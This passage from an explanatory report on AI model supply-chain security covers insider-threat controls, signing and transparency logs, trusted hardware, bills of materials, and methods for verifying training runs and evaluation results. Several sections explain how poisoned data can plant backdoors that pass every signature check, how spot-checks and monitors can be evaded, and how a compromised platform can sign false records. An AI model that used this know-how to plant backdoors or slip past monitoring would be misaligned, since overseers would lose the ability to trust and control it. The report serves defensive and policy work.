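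Most of these controls make theft harder. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 28 hours to leave the network, which gives staff time to notice. The controls do much less to stop someone from corrupting a model with 250 documents, because that is very little data and it doesn't have to leave the network.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its internal AI traffic. The monitor samples 25% of the most consequential actions in common coding tools and 0.2% of most other traffic in which models use tools. If it samples each action independently, the chance that it samples at least one of ten harmful actions is 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower rate. It may still not recognise a sampled action as harmful. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some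 of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Regulators can't yet count on receiving even this much detail from every company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage risks from using their own models internally, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does mention insider threats, and applies to the companies that sign it. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators three kinds of evidence about insiders:

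- **Means:** how much more an internal model would help someone build a weapon than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk roles, what security rules staff have broken, and how it handles anyone who causes concern.
- **Opportunity:** how many people can use, fine-tune or copy each model, how many can use versions with weaker safety filters, what the company logs, and what happened when testers played the part of an insider.

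The evidence on opportunity is the most useful, because a regulator can compare the numbers across companies and ask why so many people need access. The evidence on motive is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as reassuring if the vetting is thorough, but a company that flags nobody may not be looking. Delaney and colleagues would keep all this evidence in a confidential annex because the details could help an insider, so the public would have to rely on the regulator's ability to judge it.

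### What the controls cost

Careful review takes time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer proposed about 44 changes in April 2026. If two colleagues spent 15 minutes each on every change, reviewing one developer's work would take about 22 hours a month. A company racing to release its next model is unlikely to review every change that carefully. Banerjee and Aarne think lost productivity already keeps companies from adopting many of the protections they recommend.

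Secrecy can also hinder safety work. Banerjee and Aarne concede that dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams may make the filters worse, and that it gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. Those people would also be the most dangerous insiders. Giving people only the access their jobs require may keep safety researchers away from training data, although auditors in the hidden-objective experiments did much better when they could search it.

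The effect on staff is harder to measure, but false alarms alone could do a lot of damage. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are disloyal, and its monitoring flags 80% of disloyal employees and 2% of loyal ones. It would flag four disloyal people and about 100 loyal ones. If the company treats all of them as suspects, their colleagues may become less willing to admit mistakes or report concerns, and the company would lose warnings that its software can't replace.

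Good records can protect honest staff from suspicion. If Anthropic had logged what its agents were doing when they deleted those jobs, the employee who started the agents might have been able to show that the deletion was an accident.

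## What do signed records of data, code and weights prove?

A developer's internal logs help only people who can read them and trust whoever keeps them. A bank that wants to run the developer's model needs records that come with the model file and that it can check on its own machines. Several projects have created such records, mostly by adapting tools for ordinary software.

### A chain of records for one model

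Suppose the developer fine-tunes a language model on 40,000 examples. Once reviewers approve the dataset, a program computes its digest, and the developer signs a short record giving the digest, the sources of the examples and the filters it used. If the data fills many files, the program computes a digest for each file, lists the digests, and computes the digest of that list.

The training job accepts only the approved data, as under the strong rules for limiting insiders. When training ends, the training platform signs a statement about the weights. A common format for this statement comes from *in-toto*, an open framework for recording who carried out each step in making a piece of software. An in-toto statement has a *subject*, which is the digest of an artefact (here, the weights), and a *predicate*, which contains claims about that artefact. Here the predicate lists the digests of the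 dataset and the base model, the version of the training code, the settings, the software libraries and the type of processor. One signature covers both the subject and the predicate. SLSA, which also defines security levels, supplies a standard format for claims about how a build was done.

Testers then sign statements of their own, with the same digest as the subject and the test scores as the claims. (Proving that the scores really came from those weights is a separate problem.)

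The bank's software downloads the weights and the statements, computes the digest of the weights, and applies a written policy. The policy might require that:

- the developer's training platform signed a statement about exactly these weights;
- the statement names a dataset that the developer's reviewers approved;
- a tester the bank trusts signed the scores, and the scores are high enough.

If the model breaks any of these rules, the software does not load it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) explain in *Atlas* that in-toto also lets a developer specify in advance who must carry out each step and in what order. A model that was never tested would then fail the check even if every signature on its other records was genuine.

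### Signing and logging

A publisher signs a file with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Private keys are hard to keep safe for years, and anyone who steals one can sign any file as the publisher. *Sigstore*, a set of tools and services created in response to the SolarWinds attack, avoids long-lived keys.

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how signing with Sigstore works. The publisher's computer creates a new key pair, and the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the public key to that login and typically expires after about ten minutes. The publisher signs the file's digest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. After that, the publisher no longer needs the private key.

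Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. It arranges the entries in a *Merkle tree* by computing a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest, the root, is left. To prove that one entry is among 100 million, Rekor supplies only about 27 other digests, one for each level of the tree, and anyone can use them to recompute the root. Anyone who saved an earlier root can use it to detect later changes to old entries.

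The publisher puts the resulting files next to the model. *Sentry* (2025) describes a layout in which an envelope holds the in-toto statement and its signature, and a bundle holds the envelope and the certificate or public key needed to check the signature.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool that signs models of any size or format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). To check a model, the user specifies whose signature to expect and which login provider should have vouched for the signer, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Checking the signer's identity matters because an attacker can also get a valid certificate, but only under their own login.

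Signing a model takes little compute, and nearly all the time goes into calculating the digest. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.4 seconds and Llama-3.1-405B, at 2.3 terabytes, in 32 minutes. The steps after the digest took about half a second in both cases.

Few publishers have signed their models so far. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature, which made publishers manage their own keys. NVIDIA, by contrast, has used the OpenSSF format since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its public catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

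A signature protects only those who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to arrange this check by hand when they download a model to serve it, although one Sigstore tool can insert it before a model starts. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares each download with a checksum, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves checking the signature to the customer as a separate task. A checksum catches a damaged download but may not catch a model replaced by an attacker, because someone who can replace the model on a website can often replace the checksum too.

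### What trusted hardware adds

A statement about training is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. If the developer rents machines from a cloud company, an administrator there could change the training code while it runs and leave the record unchanged. Trusted hardware makes this harder. The processor keeps the program's memory separate from the rest of the machine, computes a digest of the software loaded there, and signs it with a key that the administrator can't extract. The bank then has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software, but not the administrator.

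Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel designed Atlas around this idea. A program on the training provider's machines computes a digest of every artefact that enters or leaves each stage. It also records the operations, the settings, and how the weights change during training. At the end of each stage, it signs all this with a key generated in the trusted hardware. Each signed record includes the digests of the records for that stage's inputs, so a checker can follow the chain from the finished model back to the original data. A transparency log stores the records and the expected digest of each artefact.

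The researchers built a prototype using Intel's trusted hardware and an extended version of Rekor. They ran it while fine-tuning two small models, one for general language tasks and one for ranking search results. In these preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to the cost of training. If that held for the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, it would add at most about $220,000 to the $2.75 million training cost.

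That figure may not apply to large models, which developers train on thousands of graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that trusted hardware doesn't yet cover such processors well. Atlas also assumes that the organisation running the log is honest and that the hardware has no known flaws, and it doesn't address physical attacks on the machines. In the prototype, the program that checks the records runs alongside the one that creates them, which was convenient for a demonstration but would suit an outside verifier poorly.

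Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) concentrate on the other end of the chain in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a four-page position paper. They propose a gate that checks a model's records before the model enters a company's systems, then allows it, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate scans the file, quarantines it, and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signed copy in a safer format.

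| | Spoczynski and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about training | Digests of all inputs and outputs, operations, settings, changes to the weights, state of the machine | Versions of data and code, libraries, settings, type of processor, logs, digest of the weights |
| Claims about release | Expected digests, and the model's history back to its data | File format, any embedded code, scan and test results, permissions the model needs |
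| Who signs | A program on the training provider's machines, with a key from trusted hardware | Not specified, though the signatures go through Sigstore |
| What they built | A prototype, tried on two small models | A design and a plan for testing it |
| Added cost | Under 8% of training, in preliminary tests | Not measured |

The strength of a signed record as evidence depends heavily on who signs it. If the developer signs all the training claims, the bank has little more than a model card that the developer can't quietly change later. If separate hardware signs them, then to fake a claim the developer would have to defeat the hardware or give it false information about its inputs.

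### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* is a list of everything that went into a product. Software companies have used them for years to find which of their programs contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials adds datasets, base models, licences, evaluation results and known limitations. The two main standards are CycloneDX and SPDX, both originally made for ordinary software. Tan and colleagues, for example, would put their release claims in a CycloneDX file.

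A bill of materials isn't evidence unless someone signs it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, warns that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change the digests listed in them. It recommends signing the files separately.

Most model publishers haven't supplied enough information to fill in a useful AI bill of materials. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2.9 million public model records from Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and used a program to generate a bill for each from whatever the publisher had provided. The required fields, which cover little more than the file's structure and the model's identity, were always complete. Fields for limitations,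 safety risks and environmental impact were often empty or nearly empty, and many models lacked a meaningful description. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the study shows what bills for these models could contain but not how many publishers issue one.

### Four attacks on the chain

The bank's checks work well against some attacks and not at all against others.

**Someone swaps the weights after release.** An attacker uses a leaked access token to replace the model on a sharing site. The new file has a different digest, so it no longer matches the developer's signed statement. If the attacker signs the new file, the bank's software will reject it because the signature carries the wrong identity. The bank needs the file to make these checks. A customer who uses the model over the internet never sees the weights, and Sharif notes in a proposal to the body that sets internet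 standards that no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version.

**Someone alters the dataset after the developer records it.** If this happens before training, the dataset's digest no longer matches the recorded one and the training job stops. If it happens afterwards, perhaps because an insider wants to remove poisoned examples before an audit, the auditor recomputes the digest and sees the mismatch. Auditors who rely on the training data, as in the hidden-objective experiments, can use a signed digest to check that nobody has edited the data since the developer recorded it.

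A developer can answer some questions about a dataset while keeping it secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a way to publish one short value for the whole dataset and later prove that a particular item is or isn't in it, without revealing the other items. Computing the value for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. An author could use this to ask whether a developer trained on a certain book. It would be less useful for finding poisoned data, because the auditor has to know the exact text to ask about, and a copy with one changed letter would count as a different item. The proof also applies only to the dataset the developer registered and, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, doesn't establish that the developer trained on it.

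**The developer faithfully records poisoned data.** Suppose 250 of the 40,000 examples were already poisoned when the reviewers approved the dataset. The program computes the digest correctly, the training job reads exactly the approved file, and the platform signs a true statement. All the bank's checks pass, so it installs a model with a backdoor. A digest can show that a file hasn't changed, but not whether its contents are safe. Tan and colleagues accept this limit and say that subtle backdoors may need other tests. If someone later discovers the poison, the developer can use the records to find every model whose statement names that dataset.

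**A compromised training platform can sign a false statement.** An intruder who controls the platform can train the model on different data, then have the platform sign a statement naming the approved dataset. The signature is genuine and the digest of the weights is correct, so the bank accepts the model. Google (2025) says the guarantee from model signing holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

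Something similar happened to ordinary software early in 2026. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers used a compromised component to get into the automated build system of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, and published a version that stole cloud passwords and other secrets. That version's signatures were valid because the project's real build system had produced it.

Trusted hardware would stop some attacks of this kind. If the hardware computes the digest of the data as it enters training, an intruder can't easily train on one dataset and record the digest of another. But if the malicious code is already part of the approved training software, the hardware's record will correctly show that the approved software ran.

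### When users run a converted copy

Many people who run models on their own computers download a smaller version that someone other than the developer has made by rounding the weights to lower precision, which is called *quantisation*. This changes the file, so the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't match it. The person who converted it can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and sign that file just as validly.

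To check the conversion, someone would have to repeat it and get the same file. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for converted models, and could assess 198 of them. An outsider could obtain the original inputs for 148, but none of the 198 recorded enough about the software environment to make the conversion repeatable from the record alone. The publishers are only partly to blame, because the format has no field for this information.

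Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of these collections. Using only the published descriptions, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format. Next, they worked out how the compiler combined certain arithmetic steps and, for some models, how strongly the converter had compressed each part. With these missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

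They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse on a standard measure. If publishers adopted this setting and recorded the other inputs, anyone could check a conversion as easily as they can rebuild a program, without trusting the converter. An exact match matters because, if honest conversions can differ slightly, an attacker can hide small changes among the differences. However, an exact match would only link the converted file to the original weights, and an honest conversion might preserve any backdoor they contained.

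### Does signing only move the trust?

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA still require trust, but move it from the artefact to the *attestor*, the person or machine that signs. Outsiders can't readily rebuild a trained model and compare the result, so the signed statement is their only evidence of how the developer made it. An attacker can then target the attestor, as the LiteLLM attackers did with the build system.

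This is the lack of *verifiability*, one of the four missing properties they list. Of the other three, *versioning* means being able to save a working combination of parts and return to it later. They cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not go back to the earlier version. *Observability* means being able to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. If a company updates its document search, its filters and its standing instructions in the same two weeks, and the answers get worse, it may not be able to tell which change was responsible. *Traceability* means being able to list everything that went into an artefact and everything made from it. After the Stanford Internet Observatory found abuse images in LAION-5B, it recommended withdrawing models trained on that dataset where feasible, but no software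 could list them.

Signed digests would help with versioning and traceability if developers publish them. Cesarano and Monperrus object that in-toto and SLSA can describe only repeatable steps with a single input, whereas a model may have several parents. The claim about single inputs seems too strong, because C2PA's guidance already records a fine-tuned model as the product of a base model and a dataset, and Atlas links each output to all of its inputs. Their point about repeatability is stronger, because a checker can have a record of every setting of a training run and still not know which weights it should have produced.

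Their preferred remedy is to make the part that needs trust as small as possible. Preparing the data, converting file formats and quantising the weights can be made repeatable, so outsiders could check those steps by redoing them. Only the training would then rest on a signed statement. Liu and Tsai's results support this for quantisation, at least for recent files whose publishers disclose the inputs.

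Defenders of signing can reply that a public log makes lying riskier. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare Rekor to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its designers created it after hackers broke into DigiNotar in 2011, a company that issued such certificates. A company can still issue a false certificate, but the logs let the website's owner see it, and the company can't plausibly deny having signed it. A false statement about a model would likewise stay in the log under its signer's name, where a court, a customer or a regulator could find it years later.

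The reply is convincing for some lies. A developer who watches the log will notice if someone uses a stolen login to sign a model the developer never released. A developer who gives two customers different weights under the same version name also risks exposure, because both sets of signatures are public.

The case for public logs is weaker for false statements about training than for false certificates. Certificate Transparency works because website owners know which certificates they requested and can recognise a false one. Nobody outside the training platform has comparable knowledge of which data went into a model. If an intruder has taken over the platform, even the developer will see only the signature it expected. The evidence may also implicate the wrong party, since the log would name the developer's platform and not the intruder. The risk of exposure gives signers a reason to be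 careful, but somebody still has to discover that a statement is false, either by repeating part of the training or by demanding proof that it happened as recorded.

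## Can an outsider verify how a model was trained?

The obvious way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat it. For the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, that would cost roughly $2.75 million, and it is possible only because the Allen Institute published the data and code. A government could occasionally afford this, but a bank choosing a chatbot could not. The result might also be inconclusive, because the new weights would differ from the originals even if the developer had been honest.

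### Why honest runs differ

Part of the difference comes from deliberate randomness. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two runs of the same procedure from different starting weights end at different but equally valid weights, so a checker has no single right answer to compare with. This randomness is easy to control because a program's random choices follow from a starting number called the *seed*. A developer who records the seed and the order of the *batches* (the groups of examples the model processes between adjustments) lets others repeat the same choices.

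Rounding is harder to control. Engineers can fix the order of the additions if they accept slower training, but two types of processor may still split up the same sum differently. Liu and Tsai found differences between processors even with quantisation, which is far simpler than training.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) extract the compiled program for a single training step. The program keeps no hidden information between steps, so the same machines can replay the step exactly. A checker can also start from a saved copy of the original run and repeat only a short stretch, which leaves little time for differences between the two runs to grow.

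Mismatches between honest runs can still be noticeable. Nguyen and colleagues reran 50-step stretches of their own honest runs and set their tolerance at ten times the largest error they found. For a small image classifier, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 is the full distance the weights moved during the stretch. Some honest reruns therefore missed by about 8% of that distance after only 50 steps. Unlike someone using Wheeler's double-compiling, someone checking a training run has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

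### Logging a run and repeating parts of it

Hengrui Jia and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted a check that works for any kind of model, adds little to the cost of training, and costs less than training itself. It goes roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, and records which examples the model used between one checkpoint and the next, with signatures of those examples. The log also includes the settings needed to repeat the work.
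2. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log.
4. The verifier accepts the log if every difference is within the tolerance.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log in one line:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

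Here θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ is the data recorded after it, g is the training procedure, and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε must be large enough to allow for rounding differences in honest training, which also gives a forger some leeway. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers found ways to construct passing logs with less computation than honest training requires. A passing log is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed, since it may not record the work that produced the model.

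Storage is another problem. Suppose a developer saves 10,000 checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight model, each containing the weights and the two running averages per weight needed to resume training. At four bytes per number, the log would take up nearly four petabytes.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a different approach in 2023, called *proof-of-training-data*. Language models briefly become unusually good at predicting text they have just seen, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint does best on the data that the developer says came just before it. This makes it harder to invent a training history, but according to Liu and Sharma, it detects undeclared data poorly. A model that has learned all the declared text in the declared order will pass, even if it has also learned poisoned text that the developer left out.

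### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false, the verifier picks k segments at random, and rerunning a false segment always exposes it. Each pick misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments altered | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
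| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| One segment in 10,000 | 1% | 3% |

These figures are encouraging if the developer skipped a large part of the training or used the wrong dataset throughout. The number of checks needed depends on the share of the run that was altered and hardly at all on its length. If the Olmo 3 run consisted of 10,000 equal segments, rerunning 300 of them would cost about $82,500.

Spot-checks are much worse at catching a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 250 poisoned documents contain about 287,000 tokens, which could fit into a single batch of a large training run, and so into one segment. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered segment in 10,000, the verifier would have to rerun 9,500. An attacker who puts all the poison in one segment runs some risk of failure, because later training might wear the backdoor away, as it slowly did in the German experiment by Souly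 and colleagues. A backdoor inserted near the end of the run would have less time to fade, so a sensible verifier would always check the last segments as well as a random sample.

### SciCheck's trial of spot-checks

Nguyen and colleagues tested this arithmetic on real training runs. In their system, SciCheck, the trainer publishes a full description of the planned run before starting. At the end of each *epoch*, or pass through the data, the trainer posts one digest of all that epoch's checkpoints to a public record. After that, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. The trainer can delete the checkpoints for the other segments, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests.

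A second check uses only statistics that the trainer reports for every step, such as the size of the *gradient* (the list of adjustments that the training procedure computes for the weights). The most useful statistic measures how closely the adjustments agree in direction. If a saboteur reverses the sign of a share s of the adjustments, this measure falls to (1 − 2s)² of its value without sabotage, so reversing 10% reduces it to 64% and reversing 30% reduces it to 16%. The verifier rejects a run if the measure falls below 40% of its value in the verifier's own training run.

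The researchers trained 2,700 small models to sort simulated particle collisions, tell cats from dogs, or compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits. Some trainers reversed signs, some corrupted the data, and some stopped early and faked the rest of the record. A spot-check of ten segments per run exposed every run with reversed signs or corrupted data, because those attacks altered every step.

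Faked records were harder to catch. The statistics did not help detect them, because the cheats had copied the figures from their own genuine training. When the last 10% of a run was fake, the formula predicted that about 35% of these runs would escape ten checks, and 31–49% did. When half was fake, none escaped. Most of the escapes occurred because the verifier happened not to draw a fake segment. In one case the verifier drew a partly fake segment, in which the trainer had really computed 35 of the 50 steps. It passed because its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

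SciCheck rejected none of the honest runs in two of the three groups and 4.4% in the third, the image classifier. Checking one submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, because the verifier first trains a reference model to set the tolerances. The spot-check itself took under 1.5 seconds, so the method is more practical when one reference run can be used to check many submissions.

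The researchers also tested only small models, the largest with about 500,000 weights, a tiny fraction of a modern language model's. They didn't test the lower-compute forgeries that had undermined proof-of-learning, and they didn't build the public record. A trainer who learns the draws epoch by epoch could also wait until the last draw and then safely fake the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that the trainer never knows when the checks are over.

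### Proving the calculation without showing it

Re-execution requires the developer to show the verifier some of the data and weights. A hospital may be unable to share patient records, and a company may refuse to share its weights. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it.

The developer first publishes *commitments*, short values that fix the secret data and weights without disclosing them. The developer then rewrites the training calculation as a huge set of equations that the secret numbers satisfy only if the calculation was correct, and produces a proof that it knows such numbers. The verifier can check this proof in a fraction of a second because it tests the equations only at randomly chosen points, where a false solution would pass with negligible probability.

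Producing the proof is the slow part. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving each update of a 32-billion-weight model could take almost an hour, and training involves many thousands of updates. The two systems below avoid this delay by proving less.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes a way for a hospital's staff to confirm that a medical chatbot learned from data the hospital approved. The hospital signs a description of each dataset, which includes a digest of its contents. The provider fine-tunes a model and calculates ΔW, the new weights minus the old ones. The provider also derives a list of numbers v for each layer of the model from the signed description and some secret random numbers. It then multiplies each entry of ΔW by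 the matching entry of v and adds up the results. For example, if ΔW were (0.2, −0.1) and v were (3, 5), the sum would be 0.1. Someone who substituted a different ΔW would almost certainly get a different sum.

With each answer, the provider proves that the hospital signed the description, that the sums are correct, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer. None of this shows that the approved data produced ΔW. Under this protocol, a provider could apparently fine-tune on other data, calculate the sums using the hospital's signed description, and still prove all four statements truthfully. The paper's formal definition of cheating covers only the use of a description that the hospital never signed. Ruling that out falls well short of showing, as the paper claims, that the model could not have reached its state without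 exposure to the approved data.

Namazi and colleagues tested the system on an 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned with 800 biomedical questions. They report that a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds to produce and 1.06 seconds to check, but their later comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds and 1.5 seconds. The times for 8, 16 and 32 layers also match those for one, two and three datasets to the hundredth of a millisecond. At least one of these sets of figures is probably a mistake.

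Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, do try to prove the training steps. They reduce the computation this takes by using *LoRA*, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin tables of numbers whose product is added to those weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, LoRA with a *rank* (the width of the thin tables) of 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

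Before training, the developer commits to the starting model, the dataset, and a list of rules on things such as the learning rate and permitted data sources. For each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the rules. Each proof includes the digests of the model before and after the step, so nobody can leave a step out. The developer then merges all the proofs into one. The rules can include quotas, so an auditor could confirm that medical examples made up no more than 5% of an epoch without seeing any of them.

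Proving took 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. A pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 has 3,125 steps, so at rank 8 the proofs would take about 15 hours if the developer made them one after another. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. The equations have to approximate some of the functions in a language model, which made the model's predictions 2–3% worse on a standard measure.

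These results would be impressive, but they need confirmation. The figures are the paper's own, its main results omit the base model's size, and long passages deal with unrelated subjects such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's method comes closest to covering the main training of a language model with bearable overhead. It combines spot-checks with a continuous record, and a program on the developer's own machines runs the checks during training. For every update, the program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, digests of the training procedure's running averages, and a digest of the batch. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. The verifier later checks that each update starts where the last one ended and that the chain leads to the released weights.

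After recording an update, the program uses the record to make a random draw, which gives a 1% chance that it will repeat the update and compare the results. The developer can't tell in advance which updates will be repeated. The program repeats them immediately on the same machines, so nobody has to store thousands of checkpoints or send them to an outsider.

Computing an ordinary digest of billions of weights after every update would take too long, so Liu and Sharma multiply the weights by a small, fixed set of random directions and compute a digest of the result. Small or local edits to the weights would change this digest. Someone could alter the weights without changing it, but only by altering a large number of them in a coordinated way.

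For a model with 2.02 billion weights, split between two processors, the overhead added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. If the same increase in training time held for the Olmo 3 model, it would add about $520,000. But the measurements covered only 100 million tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 training mix contained 5.9 trillion, and large runs use thousands of processors.

The adversarial tests used a model with 100 million weights. The researchers inserted, removed and replaced training text without declaring it, and the method caught nearly all the attacks that were large enough to count as poisoning by the standards of earlier research. It detected insertions much better than proof-of-training-data did. The researchers also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same, including by restricting the changes to directions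 that the fingerprint does not measure. At normal numerical precision, the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

However, the attacks on the data were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch by repeating 1% of the updates. If an attacker tampers with m updates, the chance that the program repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^m. This is 95% for 300 updates but only 1% for one, and the batch for one update can be large enough to hold 250 poisoned documents. Repeating more updates would help but would take more computation.

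The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the checking program. It runs on the developer's machines and holds the signing keys, and its only protection is deliberately scrambled code. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. Trusted hardware would provide a stronger barrier, and they describe a slower version that uses cryptographic proofs instead.
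- The verifier has the complete starting state of the model.
- The training code is short, since a developer could otherwise hide data in it.
- The verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer can't keep restarting until the random draws miss the tampering.

The first assumption matters most because a developer who extracted the keys could sign a false record of an entire run. The tests on the data and weights provide no evidence about how hard the keys are to extract.

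### The methods side by side

| Method | What it shows | What must still be trusted | Cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition | The recipe produces a similar model | The judgement that the two models are similar enough | One more training run | Whatever the checker can afford |
| Proof-of-training-data | The checkpoints fit the declared data and order | That the developer added nothing else | Fairly low, according to Liu and Sharma | About 100 million weights, in their comparison |
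| Proof-of-learning, as adapted in SciCheck | The sampled segments follow from the declared data and settings | The verifier, and the segments nobody checked | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | 500,000 weights |
| ZKPROV | An authority signed the dataset's description, and the provider committed to a change in the weights | That the dataset caused the change | 1.45 or 122 seconds per proof, and 1–1.5 seconds to check it | Fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model |
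| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every fine-tuning step used committed data and followed the rules | The base model | 17–31 seconds per step, and 0.18 seconds for the final check | LoRA of rank 16 |
| Training Witnesses | A linked record leads to the released weights, with 1% of the updates repeated | The scrambled program on the developer's machines | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.02 billion weights, over 100 million tokens |

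A company that fine-tunes a model for a hospital could plausibly use proofs like those of Akgül and colleagues, if others can reproduce the results. For the main training of a leading model, nobody has demonstrated a method that an outsider could rely on without trusting something under the developer's control.

### Faulty data and missing data

Like signed records, these methods test whether the developer used the stated data, not whether that data was safe to use. If the hospital signs a dataset that already contains poisoned examples, the resulting model would pass every check. Stronger proof of the training makes the earlier review of the data more important, because only that review could have stopped this attack.

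A developer might also train on undeclared data in addition to the stated data. The protocol that Nguyen and colleagues describe doesn't require the checked segments to form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so a trainer could log one run and submit the model from another. They say that comparing the end of each segment with the start of the next would prevent this. Akgül and colleagues link every step in this way, which rules out undeclared data during fine-tuning. However, their proof begins with the base model, so a backdoor already in that model could survive.

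Liu and Sharma go further by letting a verifier check whether a particular passage was absent from the whole training run. Their program records a short code for every stretch of text of a set length, and the verifier searches the record for that passage's code. They claim protection against both false reports of absence and false reports of presence only when the developer publishes the training data and procedure as well as the weights. Like the dataset proofs that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded or translated copy of a test question.

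## Can an evaluation result be trusted, and does it describe the model being served?

Most customers will never see a proof of training, so they judge a model largely by its test scores. Suppose a developer advertises that its model solves 80% of the problems in a well-known programming test. A customer can rely on that figure only if four things are true:

- the test is sound, so that good work passes and bad work fails;
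- the testers chose a fair set-up and counted the results fairly;
- they ran the test as they say they did;
- the model they tested is the one that now answers customers.

An evaluation score is misleading if the test is broken, even if it was run honestly. A score from a good test is also misleading if the company no longer serves the model that was tested.

### Tests that mark right answers wrong

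SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed. It writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem. Developers widely used it to compare models.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which found serious faults in at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test looks for a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a model that solves the problem under another name fails. In another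 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault, but the problem has tests for three because the programmer who wrote the original fix had dealt with all three at once.

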